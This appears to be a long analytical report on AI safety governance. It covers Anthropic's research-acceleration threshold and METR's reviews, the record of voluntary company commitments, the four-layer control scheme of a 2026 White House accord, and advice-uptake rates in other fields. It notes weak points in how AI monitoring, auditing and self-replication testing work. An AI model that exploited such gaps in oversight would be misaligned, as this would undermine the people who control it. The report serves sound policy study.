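By July 2026 Anthropic had rewritten the February definition. A model able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would meet the threshold. So would a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines as an observed or expected doubling of the rate of progress that it can plausibly attribute in large part to automated research. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. If progress would normally multiply a model's effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years of progress in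 one and multiply that power by 81.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so she estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for software alone to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the company has no extra computing power, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, so she puts the speed-up needed today at roughly tenfold, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

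In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's treatment of this risk in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR said that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automated research. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used. METR published two versions of the review, one on the report as it stood and one on the report with the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

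In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version that METR saw was less definite, and put the central estimate of the speedup at just below two times, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

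Anthropic also revised its prospectus twice while preparing to sell shares to the public, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. On October 26 it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by July. METR calculated that figures in the private report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, and thought the public report had understated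 the acceleration.

"Less than two" is accurate, but few readers would guess from it that the figure was 1.97. The estimates were also far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's companion study put the more recent acceleration at about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Within that range, whether a company reports the threshold as "met" or "not yet" met depends on how it treats uncertainty. In 2025 Anthropic had introduced ASL-3 because it couldn't rule the danger out. In August 2026 it couldn't rule out that it had passed the research threshold either, but it reported that it had not.

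On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's future. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

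The finding did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, and systematic checks of how its models behave. The company must also publish risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Under the 2023 promise, a company in this position would at least have had to ask whether its safeguards were good enough to continue training.

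METR's part in the decision is hard to establish. Three days before METR published, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and five days after, it announced its change of view. It is hard to tell from these dates whether Anthropic was responding to METR or reached its own judgement. METR had worked with Anthropic's confidential data, and the company had the right to redact METR's reports before publication, so its executives probably knew the conclusions before November 2.

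Anthropic also had its own reasons. It held the same data as METR and had privately accepted in August that the figure might exceed two. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it plays down a known risk, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted a clearer statement regardless of what METR thought. METR said that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold in July, whereas Anthropic based its November decision on future progress and did not concede that the August report had been wrong.

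METR's review had a clearer effect on what the public knew. Without it, readers of the August report would have known only that the acceleration was below two. In November they learned that by Anthropic's private figures it was almost exactly two, and that METR thought the company might already have crossed the threshold. By then, Anthropic had been working for almost four months past the July date in question.

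## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have also made safety promises to governments, which, unlike their own frameworks, they cannot rewrite alone. Many of the largest signed one set at the White House in 2023, another at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a third at the White House in September 2026. In December 2026, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies backing ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

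The White House and Seoul documents set no penalty for breaking a commitment. A company that breaks one risks mainly its reputation, and only if the breach becomes known.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September. Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The companies promised to:

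- red-team their models;
- share information about dangers with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run;
- reward outsiders who report faults;
- mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on what their models can do and where they fail;
- study risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

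The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues took effect. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave each company one point or zero on each. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports.

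The average score was 53 percent (abstracts of the paper give 52 or 54). OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. The figure of 22.9 percent for this commitment in the published results section must be wrong, because only five companies earned any of the three points available and none earned all three, so the average could not exceed 21 percent.

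The individual indicators are more informative than the averages.

| What the company promised | Companies that earned the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report what its models should not be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information about risks through a forum | 7 |
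| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for every danger the commitments list | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

### Silence counts as failure

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept its promise, though it may still have done so. A company with excellent security that it never disclosed would score the same as one that left its model weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done.

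Silence about security is also the easiest to excuse, because details of a company's defenses would help a thief. The 17 percent figure is therefore probably the study's weakest measure of what companies do. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could be harmful, but reply that at least one company had met each security indicator with public evidence, so the others could have disclosed something.

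The method can also overstate how well a company kept its commitments. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment on marking AI-generated content had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 percent.

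So the study measures disclosure as much as conduct, and it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45 percent, though both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If they are right, the high scorers might have done much of the same work without the commitments.

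Companies' own accounts don't settle whether they kept their commitments. In its 2025 update on its commitments, OpenAI said its system cards inform readers about its models' limitations and what these imply for appropriate use. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI no points for reporting either limitations or appropriate uses. Both positions could be defensible, since the researchers scored only each company's flagship model and wrote their own criteria. Similarly, Meta counted publishing facts about its models as sharing information, while the researchers counted only sharing that went beyond publication. The commitments never specified what would count as keeping them, so neither side can prove the other wrong.

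### Cheap promises and vague ones

Every company reported what its models can do, information it also uses to sell them. Every company also earned the point for joining a forum, because membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute was enough. Far fewer earned points for promises that required them to build something or give something up. Only Anthropic described a program against insider threats, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had red-teamed for all the listed dangers.

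The indicator on trust and safety teams bears most directly on who can stop a release. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and document that it had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. Google had built the team's assessments into its process before each launch. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, did not earn the point. They may well have had capable teams, but the researchers did not find enough public evidence that those teams met either condition.

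Vague wording let companies comply without doing much. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* examined the rewards companies had promised to outsiders who found faults. Google, Microsoft and Meta had set up reward programs that excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies, said that even a program excluding many faults in models "arguably complies with the commitment".

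Transformer also reported that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models altogether, and treated this as a failure to keep the promise. Wang and colleagues, using evidence from up to five months later, gave OpenAI full marks on the same commitment. OpenAI may have changed the program by then, or the two assessments may have applied different standards.

More precise wording made failures easier to establish. The commitments explicitly list self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, as something to test for, so Stein-Perlman could point out that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for it. Meta conceded that it ran no specific test, but said it did assess whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which might be a precursor to self-replication.

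### Who met the Seoul deadline?

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Some had also made the White House commitments, but the new signatories included companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China and Samsung. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025.

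Most of the big American developers kept the promise they made at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, and anyone could check whether they had. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google published its first one days before the Seoul summit, so they had little more to do. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before Paris, which suggests that the deadline had some effect, at least on when the documents appeared.

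xAI was late. On the day the Paris summit opened, it published a draft that covered only future models not yet in development, and undertook to produce a revised version within three months. It missed that date too, as the Midas Project pointed out at the time, and published the finished framework in August. Mistral and Zhipu had published no framework by the deadline.

However, a company could meet the deadline with a weak document, because the signatories set their own risk thresholds. The Seoul text also includes a more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards can't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic signed the text, and 21 months later removed the pause commitment from its own policy. That removal may be compatible with the Seoul promise, depending on where Anthropic now sets its threshold for intolerable risk.

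### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. It published a short model card (Google's name for a system card) 22 days later, on April 16, and a fuller technical report at the end of the month.

Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public was already using the model. Google had opened it to users of its free chatbot within days of the launch. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks.

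Google's defense has some support in the wording of the commitments. In Seoul, companies agreed to be publicly transparent about how they assess risk, but not to publish a report on the day of release. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised reports on significant public releases but set no date for them. Google's defense is weaker given the purpose of the promise. A safety report lets outsiders judge whether a company should have released a model, and users had this model for 22 days without one. Any company could also postpone a report by calling its model "experimental" if that label were enough to justify a delay.

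OpenAI did this before Google. It published the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, three months after releasing the model, according to the dates in its own update. In the same document, OpenAI promised to publish a card for deep research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web, before it expanded access, though the tool's first paying users already had it. GPT-4o's delay was longer than Google's but drew much less attention, so public pressure enforces promises unevenly.

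### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for superalignment, its term for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Researchers need a great deal of computing power to train and test models, so this was one of the most expensive safety promises any AI company had made.

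By May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20 percent.

The number in the promise made it look precise but was hard to apply. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team might have expected 20,000 of them from the start, or the company might have planned to hand over most of those 20,000 near the end of the four years. If OpenAI owned a million chips by 2027, the full 20,000 would be only 2 percent of its computing power. The four years have not quite run out, so the company could in principle still argue that other teams' safety research counts towards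 the total.

That argument would be hard to accept given what the people on the team described, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not published how it divides its chips. The difference in outcome is unsurprising, since this promise was expensive to keep and hard to verify, whereas a safety framework is easy to write and anyone can see whether it exists. The number seems to have given the team little protection, though it gave reporters something to measure the company against.

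### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House has since listed as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

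The accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls for four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company repairs any faults. An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and ensures that the company deals with the problems they identify.

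The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, after meeting the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company says it has one |
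| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, if the company names it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Little, and a company can miss an aim without breaking a promise |

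These promises are easier to check than most of those from 2023, because by January 1 a company will either have hired an auditor or not. They are also inexpensive for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so most or all of the signatories will probably meet the December deadlines. Meeting them may change little for some companies, since OpenAI already has a board committee for safety and METR already reviews Anthropic's risk reports.

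It is less certain what the auditor can achieve. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord as saying that the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". The company designs the controls and writes the minimum standards for them, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak filter was working as intended.

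The four layers also leave open who decides whether to release a model. An auditor's finding would be advisory, since the accord gives the auditor no power to block a release. The board committee has a stronger role because it must ensure that the company fixes the faults it learns about, but how much this restrains an executive depends on who can replace the directors.

The accord sets no consequences for signatories that break their commitments (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. His task force was harsher in October, when it told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The accord acknowledges that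 governments may eventually turn its measures into law. A company that wrote them into its published safety framework might also have to follow them under California's SB 53.

The signatories and their allies disagree about how far the accord goes. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left important questions unanswered.

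Several people gave Transformer a reasonable case for starting with voluntary commitments like those of 2023. They said companies can act on a promise sooner than legislators can pass a law, and lawmakers can see a policy tried before they require it. But lawmakers can learn from the trial only if they can see the results. After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report on what they had done to keep each promise, for instance six months after signing. None of the accord's four layers is a report to the public. The accord also sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and wait years for its findings without missing a deadline.

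## How often is safety advice followed in fields that keep count?

Nobody can calculate how often AI companies override objections to a release, because companies don't publish a full list of the objections they received. Much better records exist for three advisory bodies in other fields: the committees that advise the US government on drugs, the agency that investigates US transport accidents, and Meta's Oversight Board. The headline figures, which count different things, suggest that decision-makers follow between 74 and 88 percent of their advice, but all three figures look less impressive when broken down.

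### Votes on new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. Before deciding, it can ask an advisory committee, a panel of mostly outside medical and scientific experts, to vote on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the vote isn't binding.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 with what the FDA had done by November 2022. The agency had acted in line with 262 of them, or 88 percent. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, a study of 88 meetings, found a rate of 85 percent. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against 22 percent of votes from 2008 to 2015.

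The 88 percent agreement rate overstates the committees' influence, because they usually vote yes. Of the 207 votes on new drugs that Daval and colleagues compared with the FDA's decisions, 147 were in favor. An agency that approved every drug without reading the advice would have agreed with its committees 71 percent of the time. Looking at favorable and unfavorable votes separately is more useful.

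| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved it within a year | FDA approved it by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because they leave out eight votes that a committee later replaced by voting on the same drug again.

A vote against a drug nearly always kept it off the market for a year, but the FDA eventually approved a third of these drugs. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

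Whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its committees also depends on when one counts. After a year, they disagreed about 30 new drugs, 22 of which the committee had supported but the FDA had not yet approved. By November 2022, they disagreed about 25, 20 of which the FDA had approved although the committee opposed them. This explains why Zhang and colleagues, who stopped counting after a year, found the FDA stricter than its advisers, while Daval and colleagues found it more lenient.

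A later approval doesn't always override a committee's advice, since new evidence may have arrived in the meantime. One committee voted to defer a decision on using the cancer drug pembrolizumab for a type of breast cancer until a trial had finished. The FDA followed this advice and approved the use after seeing the results. But it approved two other cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, without waiting for the results their committees had wanted to see.

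The FDA rarely went back to a committee before approving a drug the committee had opposed. It did so in six cases, and the committee changed its vote to yes each time. Advisers might therefore have changed their votes on some of the other 20 drugs, though the FDA may have brought back only those with the strongest new evidence.

Agreement doesn't prove influence either. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may simply predict what the FDA was going to do, or that the FDA may organize a committee to favor the decision it wants. The study of temporary members is relevant to the second possibility because about half the voters at a typical meeting were temporary. A majority of the temporary members agreed with the FDA's eventual action at 87.5 percent of meetings, compared with 80.7 percent for the permanent members. That gap fits the possibility that the FDA picks favorable members,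 but it is small enough to be chance.

Suspicion about how advisers are chosen has since grown. A researcher interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) complained of ad hoc committees with "apparent intellectual conflicts of interest" on subjects the administration cares about. A high rate of agreement with advisers chosen this way would be very weak evidence that the FDA follows independent advice.

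### Aducanumab, and the committees that never met

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although ten of the 11 members of its advisory committee had voted against it. Several members resigned in protest, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, said it might be "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made" in his memory. The FDA let the approval stand, unlike Axon, which paused its drones when its ethics board resigned.

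The law requires these committee meetings to be open to the public except in rare circumstances, so the advice was public without a leak, and everyone could see that the FDA was overriding its advisers on the day it did so. Publicity didn't prevent the override, but it did damage the FDA's reputation.

An agency can avoid such embarrassment by following its advisers more often or by consulting them less often. The decision on aducanumab prompted Kesselheim and others to count how many newly approved drugs had gone before a committee. The share had fallen from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021. Kesselheim is not neutral, and he also worked on the 2023 study with Daval, but both counts use public records that anyone can check. In the 2023 study, the number of committee meetings on prescription drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2020. Most of the decline came before the aducanumab controversy,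 so the controversy can't have caused it.

For example, the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for the general population, and a few months later the FDA authorized one without convening the committee again. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, takes the pattern as a sign that the FDA avoids its committees before controversial reversals. Daval and colleagues are more cautious, and mention the cost of meetings, the agency's use of other sources of advice, and disruption from the pandemic as possible reasons.

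The 88 percent figure covers only the cases in which the FDA asked for advice, and it asked less and less often. The figure may also become harder to calculate, because when a committee discusses a drug without voting, there is no clear verdict to compare with the agency's decision. Brennan (2023), in *No more FDA adcomm votes?*, reported that an FDA commissioner expected fewer votes at future meetings.

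### An agency that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, then recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and operators, but it cannot require those changes. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives an acceptance rate between 80.5 and 82.5 percent for every year from 1988 to 2008.

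Annual results probably vary more than that. The figures look like running totals, and AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* supports this reading by reporting a success rate of almost 82 percent for more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. A bad year would barely show in a running total. If recipients had accepted 82 percent of 12,000 recommendations, a year in which they accepted only half of 300 new ones would lower the overall rate by less than one percentage point. The rate is therefore good evidence about several decades but not about any particular year.

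The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and receives many of the recommendations, gives a similar figure. According to an FAA fact sheet quoted by the aviation journalist Dan Pimentel, the two agencies "agree on a course of action about 80 percent of the time". Agreement can still fall short of what the NTSB asked for. When Pimentel wrote, the NTSB wanted the FAA to require charter and commuter airlines to run formal safety management systems, while the FAA offered a voluntary program and was still studying whether a requirement was feasible.

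The NTSB, not the recipient, judges whether a response is good enough. Under the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, a recommendation stays open until the recipient has done enough, and the board can then close it as acceptable or as exceeding what it asked for. *NTSB Safety Recommendations*, a list kept by one recipient, the pipeline and hazardous cargo regulator PHMSA, also includes acceptable alternatives, unacceptable responses, and recommendations that no longer apply.

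According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, a recommendation usually takes "several years" to close. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight important recommendations, six of them with action that it considered acceptable or better. Their reference numbers appear to include the year of issue, which would date the oldest to 2004 and the newest to 2018.

Slow acceptance of safety advice can still save lives in aviation, because an airliner may fly for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months. If a company installed a stronger filter four years after an evaluator recommended it, that would count as a success under the NTSB's method, even though the company would have replaced the model that worried the evaluator long before.

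### One company, two kinds of decision

Meta's Oversight Board allows a closer comparison between binding and advisory findings because it sends both to the same company. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, the board states that Meta has kept its promise to honor the board's binding rulings on individual posts. Meta's responses to the board's advisory policy recommendations varied a great deal. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the status of those recommendations in August 2025.

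| What had happened to the recommendation | Number |
|---|---|
| Published information showed that Meta had carried it out | 60 |
| Published information showed that Meta had partly carried it out | 47 |
| Meta reported progress | 89 |
| Meta said it had done this, or already did it, without publishing proof | 47 |
| Meta declined | 46 |
| Meta left it unanswered or changed what it meant | 26 |

The board's headline figure of 74 percent covers the first four rows, which come to 77 percent. (All the rows add up to 315 recommendations, although the board gives the total as 317.) Only 107 recommendations, about a third, had led to a change that the board could confirm at least in part. The five-year review's claim that Meta "has implemented 75%" of them is far too high.

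Leaving out the 89 unfinished cases gives a fairer picture. Meta had fully or partly carried out 47 percent of the remaining 226, with evidence, and had declined, ignored or reinterpreted 32 percent. *Burden of Proof*, by Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, did the same calculation from the board's tracking data in December 2023 and found a verified share of 41 percent. Since then, Meta has either carried out somewhat more of the board's advice or provided better evidence of doing so.

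Meta and the board give different headline figures (Meta's is 80 percent), and they also disagree about when a recommendation is finished. After Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts, the board asked it to give former users access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. The board would count this as done when Meta supplied a list of those users and showed that at least 75 percent had got access in time. Meta built a new application portal, refused to share the list, citing privacy, and marked the recommendation "complete". It did describe this as implementing the advice "in part", but a count of completed recommendations would not show that.

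Meta followed binding rulings more often than advice, but a ruling only requires it to restore or remove a post, while a recommendation may require it to rebuild a system that billions of people use. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's chairs, said in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that rulings on single posts mean much in themselves. Meta can also rewrite the policies behind the rulings. In January 2025 it overhauled its hate speech rules and announced the end of its American fact-checking program without consulting the board.

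Later that year Meta did ask for advice on which countries to leave out when it expanded Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to misleading posts. In March 2026 the board urged caution in countries with high polarization, long conflicts or a history of organized disinformation. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta classes its response as "implementing in part" and promises to consider the board's criteria.

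Meta has since begun testing the feature in 16 Latin American countries, including Venezuela and Nicaragua, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. An international network of fact-checkers accuses Meta of disregarding the board. The accusation seems premature, because users can't see the notes during the tests and the existing fact-checking continues. It will be much harder to answer if Meta publishes notes in those countries without first dealing with the risks. Meta has already committed to following the advice, by its own method of counting.

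### What gives advice weight, and which AI evaluators have it

These advisers can't force anyone to act on their recommendations, but their advice is public, and it stays on a public list of unresolved recommendations until someone responds. They also don't work for the people they advise. For the FDA's committees and the NTSB, a regulator can turn the advice into an order if it agrees. AI evaluators have some of these advantages, but none has all of them.

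| Adviser | Is the advice public? | Does anyone have to respond? | Is the adviser independent? | Can a regulator impose the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees | Yes, with rare exceptions | The FDA announces its decision on the drug | Outside experts, but the FDA convenes them | Yes, the FDA itself |
| NTSB | Yes | The NTSB grades responses and keeps cases open | Yes | Often, for example the FAA |
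| Oversight Board | Yes | Meta must reply publicly within 60 days | Mostly, but Meta funds it | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | No written reply required | No, OpenAI's leadership appoints it | No |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic | Yes, after any redactions | No known duty | Yes, but it depends on Anthropic for access | No |
| British and American government testers | In part, often through the companies | No known duty | Yes, but access is voluntary | No |

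Even the Oversight Board is only partly independent of Meta. Meta funds the board through a trust and can't take the money back if it dislikes a decision, but commits funds for only a few years at a time. In May 2026, it extended the funding through 2028 (Reuters, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, 2026). Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the board since its creation, told Platformer that this arrangement "limits their willingness to push back".

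The lack of a duty to reply is the clearest gap and the easiest to fill. A company that promised to answer every recommendation within 60 days could still reject all of them, but outsiders would know what its evaluators had asked for and could count the refusals. OpenAI came close to this once, with its gpt-oss models.

### Why the rates don't carry over to AI

The 80 percent figure is a poor guide to how often AI companies follow safety advice. The FDA judges other companies' products and loses no sales when a drug is late, whereas an AI company that accepts advice against a release gives up its own revenue, perhaps to a rival. An AI company therefore seems likely to reject such advice more often than the FDA does, though no published record is complete enough to test this.

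Advisers can also raise their acceptance rate by asking for less. Shiffman and colleagues explain that the Oversight Board learned to request one specific change at a time and to state how it would judge success. This is sensible because Meta had misunderstood some early recommendations, but a narrower request is also easier to grant. Meta's *Q3 2022 Quarterly Update on the Oversight Board* (2022) likewise credits better results partly to "more targeted recommendations".

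A company can accept a larger share of its advisers' requests without becoming more willing to listen, if the advisers learn to ask for changes it is more likely to accept. Suppose it always accepts 80 percent of requests to reword a rule and 20 percent of requests to rebuild a system. If its advisers make 50 requests of each kind, it accepts 50 out of 100. If they make 80 requests for rewording and 20 for rebuilding, it accepts 68. Something like this may affect the Oversight Board's figures. In the 2023 data, changes to the text of Meta's policies made up 51 percent of the recommendations that the board had verified as fully or partly done, while changes to enforcement made up 29 percent. Enforcement changes made up 47 percent of the recommendations still in progress.

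A rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. The board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a program that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Meta agreed to adopt 26 at least in part, or 81 percent, according to Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program*. But it refused to reveal publicly which politicians and businesses the program covered, so outsiders still couldn't check who received the extra review.

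## Does an evaluator without a veto have reason to be less candid?

Meta's Oversight Board got more of its recommendations accepted partly by asking for narrower changes. An evaluator whose advice an executive can reject might go further and adjust what it reports about the danger itself. It would then be less candid, meaning that it would report less fully and plainly what it found and believes.

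Economists have studied non-binding advice since the early 1980s, though they were thinking of managers and workers or legislatures and committees, not AI. They mostly agree that an adviser who wants something different from the decision-maker has reason to slant the advice, and that the decision-maker has reason to discount it. They disagree about whether giving the adviser more power is the right remedy.

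### How a known bias makes advice vague

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An adviser knows something the decision-maker doesn't and sends a message about it. The decision-maker reads the message and then acts. Economists call the message cheap talk because it is free to send and nobody can check it. Both sides know in advance how their interests differ.

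Suppose an AI model's risk is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The executive wants the level of safeguards to equal the risk, so 0.5 for a risk of 0.5. The evaluator is more cautious and always wants 0.1 more, which here would be 0.6. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level of safeguards and the level they wanted, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

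If the executive believed every number, the evaluator would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.6 and get the decision it wanted. An executive who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, so the evaluator would have to report 0.7 for the executive to believe 0.6. The executive would then subtract 0.2, and so on. The executive can't trust exact numbers, because the evaluator always gains by adding a little more.

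A vaguer message can remain believable. Suppose the evaluator says only whether the risk is below or above 0.3. The executive's best choice is then to set safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". An evaluator that finds a risk of 0.3 would like safeguards of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both settings. It prefers the lower setting for any risk below 0.3 and the higher setting for any risk above it, so it has no reason to lie.

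The dividing line has to be at 0.3 for this to work. With a line at 0.5, the executive would choose safeguards of 0.25 or 0.75. An evaluator that found a risk of 0.45 would want safeguards of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would exaggerate the risk.

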